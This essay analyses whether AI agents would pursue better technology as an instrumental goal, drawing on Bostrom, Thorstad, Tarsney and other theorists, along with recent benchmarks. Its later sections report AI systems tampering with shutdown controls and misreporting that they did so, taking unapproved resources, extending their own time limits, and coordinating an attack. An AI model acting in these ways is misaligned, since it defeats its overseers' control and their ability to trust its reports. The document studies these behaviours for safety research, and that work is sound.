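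Contracts can leave both sides better off. Suppose a neighbouring smelter could deliver hot metal to the plant if it built an insulated wagon. The wagon would cost the smelter the equivalent of 40 units a day, 30 to build and 10 to run. Hot metal would let the plant make another 250 units a day. At a price of 100 units a day, the smelter would gain 60 and the plant 150.

Without a binding contract, however, the plant could wait until the smelter had built the wagon and then offer only 11. The smelter would be better off accepting any price above the running cost of 10 than leaving the wagon unused, but at 11 it would lose 29 units a day. If it foresees this, it will not build the wagon. A contract that fixes the price in advance makes a joint gain of 210 units a day possible without improving the wagon or the furnace.

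Contracts between people usually rely on courts, but advanced AI systems might have another way to make promises credible. Bostrom suggests that an agent could make honouring its commitments one of its final goals and let potential partners verify that it had done so. If the plant's AI could do this, the smelter would have no reason to fear a lower offer later. A method for verifying another agent's goals would be a technical achievement by almost any standard, even though it would serve only social purposes.

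Social techniques also tend to be less dependable than physical ones. Many problems that people bring to engineers, such as global warming, are at least partly social, and changing how people behave might solve them better than a new device. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a possible defence of engineers who choose a device anyway is that few methods of social action are proven. It also points out that many people are deeply suspicious of "social engineering" and would not want such methods to become as reliable as those based on physics. People might therefore resist an AI's attempt to influence them even if they had no objection to its aims.

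### Why Bostrom's list has no social goals

Bostrom's five categories don't include gaining trust, trading or acquiring influence, although these help people with almost any aim. The reader who proposed grouping all of Bostrom's goals under resources has also suggested that Bostrom left out social goals because he expected a powerful singleton, to which other agents would hardly matter. Social status is useful to an AI in a human's position, but much less so to one more powerful than the rest of the world combined.

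The explanation is a guess about Bostrom's reasons, but it fits what he wrote. He attributes much of people's desire to accumulate wealth to social concerns such as status, friends and influence. He then argues that an AI without a competitive social world would still want more resources. He also admits that his examples may need important qualifications for an agent that isn't sure whether other superintelligent agents exist, because strategic considerations complicate its reasons in ways that nobody fully understands.

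Social techniques are useful for a wide range of final goals, since agents with very different aims could all gain from a trading partner. They are useful in a narrower range of situations, because they have no value when there is nobody to deal with. They may still be among the most useful techniques for any AI that exists among people and companies today. The superpowers in *Superintelligence 8* illustrate how this could change. Bostrom counts a skill as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation. An AI might rely heavily on persuasion while gaining power and have very little use for it afterwards.

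The guess explains why social goals are absent, but not why organizational ones are, since a singleton made of many copies would need to coordinate them. The simplest explanation is that Bostrom had no reason to give organization a separate category, because it could come under technological perfection in his broad sense, or under cognitive enhancement if the copies' joint work was thinking.

### Organising several AI agents

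AI developers often have several copies of a language model work on a task together, so researchers can measure whether organisation helps. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, December 2025) is the most systematic comparison from that year that I know of.

Researchers compared a single AI agent with four ways of organising several. The agents could work separately and pool their answers, take instructions from a central agent, discuss the task with one another, or combine central direction with discussion. The researchers tested 180 combinations of organisation, model and task. They gave each system the same tools and the same budget of tokens, the pieces of text that language models read and write, so the comparison was close to a fixed-input test.

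The best organisation depended on the task. In financial analysis, where agents can examine different parts of a problem at the same time, central direction raised performance about 81% above a single agent's. Discussion among equals improved performance on web searches by about 9%. On a planning task where each step depended on the one before, every form of organisation made performance worse, by between 39% and 70%.

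The same organisation can help with one task and hurt with another. Suppose a task has ten parts, and an agent gets each part right 95% of the time. A single agent gets all ten right about 60% of the time. If a second agent checks each part and catches half of the mistakes, the figure rises to about 78%. But suppose each hand-over between the agents also introduces a mistake 5% of the time. If the parts are separate enough to need only one hand-over at the end, the pair still succeeds about 74% of the time. If they have to hand over after every part, their success rate falls to about 46%, which is worse than the single agent's.

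Kim and colleagues also found that mistakes spread much more when agents worked separately than when a central agent could check their work. Organising agents helped little or not at all, or even did harm, once a single agent could already solve more than about 45% of the problems. If that pattern holds for newer models, an AI that becomes more capable may have reason to abandon an arrangement that used to help it. The 45% figure comes from four sets of test problems and the models of 2025, so it may not be a general threshold.

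Other reported gains come partly from using more computing. In *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025), Anthropic reported that a lead agent directing several others outperformed a single agent by about 90% on the company's own research tests. But such systems used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and in a related test the number of tokens alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. Part of the gain would therefore fail the fixed-input test. Dividing the work among agents may still have been essential, because a single agent can have difficulty using so many tokens well.

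The teams of Gemini 4 agents that looked for better quantum algorithms in 2026 had a more elaborate organisation, but it isn't clear from their results how much the organisation contributed and how much the model did. To find out, researchers would have to run the same model with the same computing budget but without the shared notebook or the conferences.

In all these projects, people designed the organisation. AI agents can also organise themselves. OpenAI's agents did so in July 2026, when METR found that supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages and coordinated an attack on another company.

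When the work consists of thinking, better organisation is hard to separate from better cognition. Central direction is a technique for helping agents work together if we treat each one as a separate thinker, but if we treat the group as a single agent, it improves how that agent reasons. This problem hardly arises at the metalworking plant, because the hand-over rule changes the time at which metal enters a furnace without changing how each copy reasons.

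### What each definition costs

The narrow definition is easy to apply to a furnace, but someone who relies on it may miss large gains in what an agent can do. An overseer who watched the plant only for new equipment would see no change when the AI introduced the hand-over rule, although output would rise by a quarter. The overseer could just as easily miss the Indian plants' 17% gain.

The narrow definition also doesn't reliably exclude social techniques if it includes programs. An AI could write a program that composed persuasive applications to the electricity supplier. The program would count as technology because it is a designed artefact, but the same method in a human negotiator's head would not. Since an AI can turn almost any of its methods into a program, it could make almost any of them count as technology.

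The broad definition, by contrast, includes too much. The philosopher Joseph Pitt defined technology as "humanity at work", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this makes it difficult to distinguish technical action from action in general. The study of technology would then have to cover theories of practical reasoning and much of economics, and it would be hard to give such a general account any depth.

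The broad definition would blur the five categories on Bostrom's list. A routine for making backups is a repeatable means of self-preservation, and a negotiating method is a repeatable means of acquiring resources. If both count as technology, then predicting that an agent will seek better technology comes close to predicting that it will look for better ways to get what it wants. That prediction is very likely to be true of any competent agent, but an overseer can learn almost nothing from it about what the agent will do.

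A more informative way to divide techniques is to ask whether each would still be useful to an agent with no rivals or partners. The following table applies this question and the two definitions to several techniques.

| Technique | Narrow definition | Broad definition | Useful without rivals or partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better furnace | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Program that assigns jobs to loading arms | Only if programs count | Yes | Yes |
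| Hand-over rule among copies | No | Yes | Yes |
| Double-entry bookkeeping | No | Yes | Yes, for tracking its own stocks |
| Contract with the smelter | No | Yes | No |
| Persuasive application for electricity | No | Yes | No |

Organizational techniques such as the hand-over rule fit Bostrom's definition well enough to count as better technology. They get more output from the same inputs, and the argument that a singleton would want better methods applies to them as much as to furnaces. Social techniques are better treated separately, even though Bostrom's broad usage would include them, because their value depends on which other agents are present and how they respond.

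The division isn't perfect. Bookkeeping also has a social use, since it helps a firm convince lenders that it can repay them. Copies of an AI might come to want different things, and a rule that once only coordinated them would then have to give each copy a reason to obey it. An overseer who sees the AI add penalties to its hand-over rule should therefore ask whether the copies still share a goal.

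## Deciding whether a given agent would seek better technology

A furnace that makes more units from the same electricity is better technology for almost any metalworking plant, but the AI running a plant may have good reason to keep its old furnace. Whether it would seek the new one depends on what the change would cost and how long the AI expects to benefit.

### When an upgrade pays for itself

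Suppose getting the better furnace means making 5,000 fewer units, and the plant has to stop for two days to install it. The plant normally makes 1,000 units a day, so the stoppage loses another 2,000. The new furnace then adds 250 units a day, so it makes up the loss after 7,000 / 250 = 28 days of running. An AI that cares only about the plant's total output should keep the old furnace if its task ends before then.

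Bostrom points out that an agent must also count the cost of learning to use a technology and of integrating it with what it already has. Suppose the operators need eight days to learn, during which output stays at 1,000 units a day. The agent then forgoes 2,000 units of gains, and it must also refit the loading equipment at a cost of 1,500.

| Cost | Units | Total so far | Days of running to recover the total |
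|---|---|---|---|
| Buying the furnace | 5,000 | 5,000 | 20 |
| Two-day stoppage | 2,000 | 7,000 | 28 |
| Eight days of learning | 2,000 | 9,000 | 36 |
| Refitting the loading equipment | 1,500 | 10,500 | 42 |

If an AI with 30 days left bought the furnace, the furnace would run for only 28 of those days, and the AI would end up 3,500 units worse off. Someone who looked only at the purchase price would wrongly expect the AI to buy it.

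Often the agent won't know how long its task will last. If each day has a 2% chance of being the plant's last, the plant will run for another 50 days on average, and the furnace will add about 12,500 units, which is more than it costs. At 3% a day, the average falls to about 33 days and the furnace adds only about 8,300 units, which is less than it costs, so the AI should not get it. Two AIs with the same final goal and the same plant could therefore make opposite choices because one expects its owner to close the plant sooner.

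### Weavers who had reason to oppose better looms

Bostrom uses the Luddite handloom weavers to show that people who resist a more efficient technology needn't be ignorant or irrational. Mechanised looms made textile production more efficient, but the weavers expected to see their skills become obsolete, so they may have had good instrumental reasons to oppose the looms.

Suppose a weaver makes 10 metres of cloth a week by hand and could make 50 with a mechanised loom. The price of cloth depends on how many other people have such looms.

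| | Price per metre | Weekly income by hand | Weekly income with a mechanised loom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardly anyone else has one | $1.00 | $10.00 | $50.00 |
| Nearly everyone else has one | $0.15 | $1.50 | $7.50 |

Leaving aside the price of the loom, the weaver earns more with one whatever other people do. But the weaver would rather earn $10 in a world without mechanised looms than $7.50 in one where everybody has them. The weaver could consistently campaign against the looms and then buy one if the campaign failed. A weaver who couldn't afford one would have an even stronger reason to campaign.

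A weaver and a factory owner may both want only to feed their families and still disagree about looms because their positions differ. Bostrom concludes that technological perfection is a widely shared goal only in "a special sense", in which we judge a technology in its social context and weigh its costs and benefits by a particular agent's final values.

This narrows the thesis quite a lot for agents with competitors. We can infer only that an intelligent agent will often have reason to want better methods for itself, not that it would favour technological progress in general. The plant's AI might want the furnace but also want to keep other plants from getting it, since their extra output would lower the price of its units. A singleton has no such conflict, because nobody else's use of the technology can hurt it.

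The thesis can also become trivial if it is qualified too heavily. If "better technology" just means any technology whose benefits to an agent outweigh its drawbacks, of course the agent has reason to want it. The thesis is informative only if we can describe a technology, such as a cheaper way to generate electricity, without mentioning anyone's goals and still expect many different agents to benefit from it.

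### Technologies that a singleton might leave undeveloped

Although Bostrom expects a superintelligent singleton to perfect the technologies that help it shape the world, he lists five reasons in a footnote why it might not develop a particular one:

- It foresees that it will have no use for the technology.
- Development would cost too much compared with the expected benefit.
- One of its final values requires it to avoid that kind of technology.
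- It isn't certain to remain stable, and the technology might threaten its stability or make a collapse worse.
- It has made a binding commitment not to develop the technology.

Impatience can make developing a technology not worthwhile for a singleton. Suppose a research project would use 100 units of resources now and return 1,000 in 50 years. A singleton that discounts the future by 4% a year values that return at about 141 units today, so it should go ahead. At a discount rate of 5%, the return is worth only about 87 units, so the singleton should not start the project.

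An agent's final values can rule out a technology no matter how useful it would be. A singleton that valued an untouched Moon for its own sake wouldn't develop lunar mining, and if the orthogonality thesis is right, greater intelligence wouldn't necessarily change that value.

Bostrom suggests that a world government worried about its stability might avoid technologies that would help rebels, even if they also had good uses. Suppose a technology would add 5% to everything the government values, but a collapse would destroy all of it. If the government would otherwise be perfectly safe, it should develop the technology only if the resulting chance of collapse is below about 4.8%.

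The singleton might have made a commitment before it outgrew its rivals. For example, it could have promised them never to build a certain weapon, in a way that still binds it now that they can no longer enforce the promise.

Ordinary agents can have all of these reasons too, and they have some reasons to develop technology that a singleton lacks. Bostrom gives unwanted arms races as an example. Two rivals might each build a weapon only because the other could, but a singleton with the same final goals as either of them would not need it.

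### When conflict makes waste worthwhile

Conflict can also give an agent reason to make its own designs less efficient. Omohundro (2009) argues in *Creating a Cooperative Future* that an agent on its own will tend to organise itself into compact, energy-efficient structures. When agents are in conflict, each will try to make its structure and behaviour so complex that the others must waste resources observing and modelling it. He calls this "Mutually Assured Distraction".

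Suppose a competitor can predict exactly when the metalworking plant will need electricity, and uses this to outbid the plant for 15 of its 100 MWh a day. The plant then makes 850 units a day from the remaining 85 MWh. If the AI randomizes the plant's timetable, the competitor can no longer predict its needs and the plant keeps all 100 MWh, but the furnaces stand idle more often and output is 950 units. The AI is better off by 100 units a day, even though output per MWh has fallen from 10 units to 9.5.

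The plant now needs secrecy as well as metal units, and the random timetable is a fairly efficient way to get that secrecy. An engineer who inspected the plant might miss this and conclude that the AI didn't care about efficiency. Similarly, we shouldn't expect builders at war with one another to leave behind the tidy cables and pipes we might find on a peaceful planet.

Omohundro thinks that so much waste on all sides would give agents an incentive to make peace. He also thinks weaker agents might survive alongside stronger ones, because posing a problem can be much easier than solving it. Adding a digit to a combination lock takes very little metal but gives a thief ten times as many combinations to try. His argument assumes that P ≠ NP, the unproven conjecture that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check. Even if the conjecture is true, it implies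 only that hard problems exist, and a weak agent would also need a way to produce them using few resources.

### From being useful to being pursued

Even if a technology would clearly benefit an agent overall, Bostrom's thesis requires a further step, from the claim that something would help many agents to the claim that many agents are likely to pursue it. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) separates these claims and adds a stronger one, which he thinks the argument for catastrophic risk from AI needs. He is mainly concerned with power, but the distinctions apply equally to technology.

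| Claim | Applied to technology |
|---|---|
| Goal Realization | Better technology would raise the chances of success for a wide range of final goals and situations. |
| Goal Pursuit | A wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to seek better technology. |
| Catastrophic Goal Pursuit | They would be likely to seek it to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity. |

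Thorstad says money would help with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. An agent with several final goals may refuse to pursue one of them at the expense of the rest.

Goal Pursuit seems easier to defend for technology than for power, since improving a furnace usually harms nobody and is less likely to conflict with an agent's other values. But for the same reason, it is hard to infer Catastrophic Goal Pursuit from Goal Pursuit in this case. An agent could improve its furnaces for centuries without threatening anyone. It would become dangerous if it covered land that people need with furnaces, as in infrastructure profusion, and whether it would do that depends on how much it cares about people.

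One reply is that the bank example works only because Thorstad has scruples, which an AI might lack. Thorstad answers that a small misalignment, such as valuing green tea slightly too much, wouldn't produce a catastrophe. Anyone who expects a catastrophe has to explain why developers would deploy agents that care far too little about whether they disempower people.

One of Thorstad's examples of a search for technology comes from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who imagined an AI that is told to cure cancer as quickly as possible and gives everyone tumours so that it can test its treatments sooner. Thorstad asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would do this, and it refused, explaining that the aim was to save lives and reduce suffering. He sees this as a sign that language models understand instructions too well to follow them so literally.

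An AI's own answer is only weak evidence of what it would do, since models sometimes misdescribe even their own past actions. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) reports that a Gemini model modified the controls that were about to shut down a training run and then claimed to have left them alone.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) also objects that predictions of convergence tend to assume an agent with one overriding goal, whereas a language model learns a variety of values from human writing. This makes the model less likely to pursue one goal single-mindedly, but it doesn't remove the reasons to seek better technology, and human writing contains plenty of enthusiasm for inventions.

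### Whether technology would be a priority

The reader who proposed grouping all of Bostrom's shared goals under resources also questioned how much priority an agent would give those goals. For instance, adults would benefit from being more intelligent, but they put little effort into it because other activities usually benefit them more. To predict what an AI will do, we need to know its alternatives, and we may not have thought of them all.

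Suppose the AI at the plant has 10,500 units to spend, just enough for the furnace and everything that goes with it. It could instead spend them all on leasing a neighbouring plant that makes 400 units a day. With a year to run, the furnace would pay for itself many times over, but the AI should still choose the lease. If it could borrow enough to do both, it probably should. Competition between useful projects therefore matters most to an agent with a tight budget.

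Better technology may be a more useful goal than most alternatives for an agent that expects to last because, as Omohundro argued, the benefits last too. An AI may also find it far easier to rewrite its own code than an adult finds it to become more intelligent. But an agent can value better technology a great deal and still put most of its effort into using what it has. Even rich countries, which have good reason to take a long view, typically spend only a few per cent of their income on research and development.

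The same reader complained that nobody had said how strong these shared goals were or how many agents would have them. The agents engineers build may also differ from the ones theorists imagine. An AI with values roughly copied from people might dislike greed, or be willing to gather resources only in certain ways. Similarly, it might be reluctant to tear out a furnace that people were fond of.

What it means for a technology to help is also not entirely clear. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin argues that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. Suppose the plant can reliably make 1,000 units by Friday with the old furnace, while a new one is equally likely to make 1,250 or 900. The new furnace raises average output to 1,075 but cuts the chance of filling an order for 1,000 from nearly certain to one half. Bostrom's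 thesis is about increasing the chances that a goal will be realised, so the new furnace would help an AI that wants the highest average output but hinder one that wants to fill the order.

### Predicting an agent whose goals we don't know

Formal models might show how far an agent's goals can vary before the predictions fail. Turner and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, most ways of reshuffling an agent's goals favour keeping a larger set of options. Thorstad objects that this is little evidence about which goals an agent is likely to have. Reshuffling his own goals could make him value robbing an old lady and hate helping her across the street, but that doesn't mean he could easily have turned out that way. Similarly, if training reliably produces AIs with certain goals, the number of other mathematically possible goals doesn't matter.

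Thorstad also offers a thought experiment in which an agent can enter "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that it can never leave. If Dreamland contains enough states, the theorem implies that most goals favour going there to count sheep. That would mean people could make AIs safe just by telling them about Dreamland. Thorstad has some sympathy with the reply that a sophisticated agent would realise the states were all much alike. But if so, we can't learn much from counting states about whether the agent would avoid being shut down or seek better technology. For example, a machine that makes a thousand slightly different bolts creates many new possibilities, but they are worthless to an agent that doesn't need bolts.

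In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow finds that even if a rational agent's desires are random, it is more likely to make choices that leave less to chance and choices that preserve its present desires. Thorstad reports that Gallow also finds a tendency to keep options open, but doesn't think this supports disempowering people, since an agent with fewer others to interact with may have fewer options.

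A bias can be small. Suppose an agent has three options. One guarantees a single outcome, and each of the others is an even gamble between two further outcomes. If the value of each of the five outcomes is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, independently of the others, the guaranteed option is best about 38% of the time, compared with 33% if there were no bias.

For technology, these biases may conflict. A more reliable furnace leaves less to chance, but research may fail, so starting a research project leaves more to chance. A general workshop keeps options open, while spending 10,500 units on a furnace closes some. Gallow's results therefore seem to support the prediction that an agent would adopt a proven, general-purpose technology more strongly than the prediction that it would do research. Because the results concern random desires, an agent with known desires might have the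 opposite tendencies.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends part of the original idea. He measures an agent's power by the range of probabilities it can give to different outcomes, and considers an agent that maximises expected utility with randomly chosen goals. The random process doesn't favour any outcome in advance or rule out any pattern of values, and it almost never produces an agent that is indifferent to everything.

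Tarsney distinguishes three strengths of convergence by how likely a random agent is to choose whichever of two options ranks higher on a goal. If the goal is weakly convergent, the agent is at least as likely to choose that option as the other. If the goal is strictly convergent, the agent is more likely to choose it, and if the goal is absolutely convergent, the agent is practically certain to choose it. He proves that power is strictly convergent when one option lets the agent do everything the other does and something more. Power is absolutely convergent when the better option extends what the agent can do in every direction.

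He applies this to survival, information and resources, but we can apply it to technology too. If someone gives the AI a better furnace and lets it keep the old one, it can do everything it could before and more, so its preference for accepting the gift is strictly convergent. If it has to give up 5,000 units and stop for two days to get the furnace, it can no longer do some things, such as deliver 1,000 units tomorrow. Neither option then includes everything the other offers, so we can't use these results to predict which one the AI will choose.

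Tarsney also considers broader measures of power, but proves that no measure can rank every pair of options and still predict a random agent's choices. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One technology would let an agent rule out any one of them, leaving the other three equally likely. Another would let it raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving the other three at 1/6 each.

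| | Expected value if it can rule out one outcome | Expected value if it can boost one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that is happy with any outcome but one | 1 | 5/6 |
| Agent that is happy with only one outcome | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Each agent values an outcome it is happy with at 1 and any other at 0. An agent that is easily pleased wants technology that protects it from the worst case, while one that is hard to please wants technology that makes the best outcome more likely. So even if we know that an agent wants better technology, we may need to know quite a lot about its goals to predict which technology it wants.

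Gallow has objected that if "power" means an ability gained without giving anything up, it is trivially true that power is useful. Tarsney replies that his results also show when an agent would give something up for power. If a technology extended what an agent could do in every direction, the agent would accept at least some small risk of a bad outcome to get it. But that risk might be one in ten or one in a billion, depending on the agent's goals.

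An agent's behavior is easier to predict when it has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Almost any agent would find this power attractive unless it already expected to do very well or would have to sacrifice a lot to get it. This supports Bostrom's decision to make his boldest claim about a singleton. Tarsney thinks that convergence may be relatively uninformative in a world with many powerful agents.

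His defence assumes that we know almost nothing about the agent's goals, and he doesn't argue that real AIs' goals will be anything like random. But he notes that a 50% chance that the first superintelligent AI would seek power would be more than enough reason to worry. Thorstad's doubts therefore weaken confident predictions of catastrophe more than they weaken the case for precautions.

### How to recognise an adopted goal

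Observing what existing AI systems do could replace some of this guesswork. A single improvement wouldn't show that a system had adopted better technology as an instrumental goal. The evidence would be much stronger if nobody had asked for the improvement, it helped the system with its task, and the system sought similar improvements when it had a different task.

These conditions exclude most of the best-known cases. People asked AlphaEvolve for better algorithms. Sakana AI's automated researcher tried to extend its own time limit without anyone asking, but it was seeking more time rather than a better method. The agent that mined cryptocurrency had no known further task that needed the money.

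Even when an agent makes a useful improvement that nobody requested, it may be acting out of habit. Programmers often tidy and speed up code, so a language model that has learned from their code might do the same without expecting to gain anything. To check, researchers could make the improvement useless and see whether the model still makes it. If it does, it is acting out of habit or has come to value efficient code for its own sake.

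### What tests of language models have measured

InstrumentalEval, a benchmark that Yufei He and colleagues introduced in 2025, contains 76 tasks in six groups: evading shutdown, hacking computer systems, making copies of oneself, hiding unwanted behaviour, strategically appearing aligned, and deception. A second language model scores each answer from 0 to 1 for how far it expresses instrumental reasoning. A score of at least 0.5 counts as instrumental behaviour.

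Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, used the benchmark to test one model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, at 16 stages of its training. They wanted to know whether reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers, for example to mathematics questions, would make instrumental behaviour more common. This seemed plausible because such training directly optimises what a model does.

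| Stage of training | Share of tasks with instrumental behaviour |
|---|---|
| After learning from example answers | 25.0% |
| After learning from pairs of better and worse answers | 38.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 46.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 22.4% |
| Final model | 11.8% |

The rate rose at first and then fell well below its starting level. Between the example-answer stage and the final model, 13 tasks changed from instrumental to non-instrumental and 3 changed the other way. The rate for a larger model in the same family also fell, from 35.5% to 22.4%.

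The exact percentages are less reliable than the overall fall. When a different language model rescored the answers, it agreed with the original judge only 69% of the time on average, and 55% at the peak. The benchmark also measures what a model writes, which needn't match what it would do with real tools. As Alparslan and colleagues acknowledge, a positive score doesn't show that the model has a corresponding goal.

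Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues tested actions instead. They gave ten models seven realistic office and computing tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut. In one task, an agent had to stop a budget shortfall from slowing a cloud service. It could reduce the service's use of resources and request more money, or take credits from another team without approval. The researchers ran every task in eight versions, three times for each model, and judged what the agent had done from the final state of the computer system.

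The models took a shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of these, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 took none. Telling the models that success was critical made no difference on average, but blocking the official procedure raised the rate from 4 in 210 runs to 37 in 210.

The most informative comparison for instrumental goals was between two versions that both permitted the shortcut. The models took it about 8% of the time when it was useful and about 0.5% of the time when it wasn't. This is good evidence that the shortcut's usefulness influenced the models, as we would expect if they were choosing it as a means to an end. In most of the cases, the agent had tried the official procedure first.

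The experiment still doesn't show that any model adopted a lasting goal of acquiring resources. Each run was short, and Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no direct evidence of coherent planning against what users wanted. They also warn that misunderstandings can look like instrumental goals. In earlier experiments, models often sabotaged attempts to shut them down, but a later analysis found that ambiguous instructions explained much of this behaviour.

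Neither benchmark measures technology-seeking separately from resource-seeking. InstrumentalEval has no task group on improving tools or methods. In *Instrumental Choices*, agents can take money, use an account with a larger computing quota or interfere with shutdown controls, but none of the shortcuts is a better way of doing the work. The budget task comes closest, since the agent can make do with less, but that is part of the official procedure, and taking the credits was the only action counted as instrumental behaviour. A score on either benchmark, high or low, therefore does not show whether an agent tends to seek better technology.

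A test of technology-seeking could use the break-even calculation from the furnace example. Suppose an agent has a queue of documents to process with a slow program. It could spend an hour improving the program to save a minute per document, or ask for a second computer. With 20 documents left, improving the program would lose 40 minutes overall, and with 200 it would save 140 minutes. An agent that improved the program only for the longer queue, without anyone suggesting it, would be treating better technology as a means to an end. If it made similar choices when scheduling deliveries or analysing measurements, that would be fairly good evidence that it had adopted better technology as an instrumental goal. Researchers could count requests for the second computer separately, as resource acquisition.
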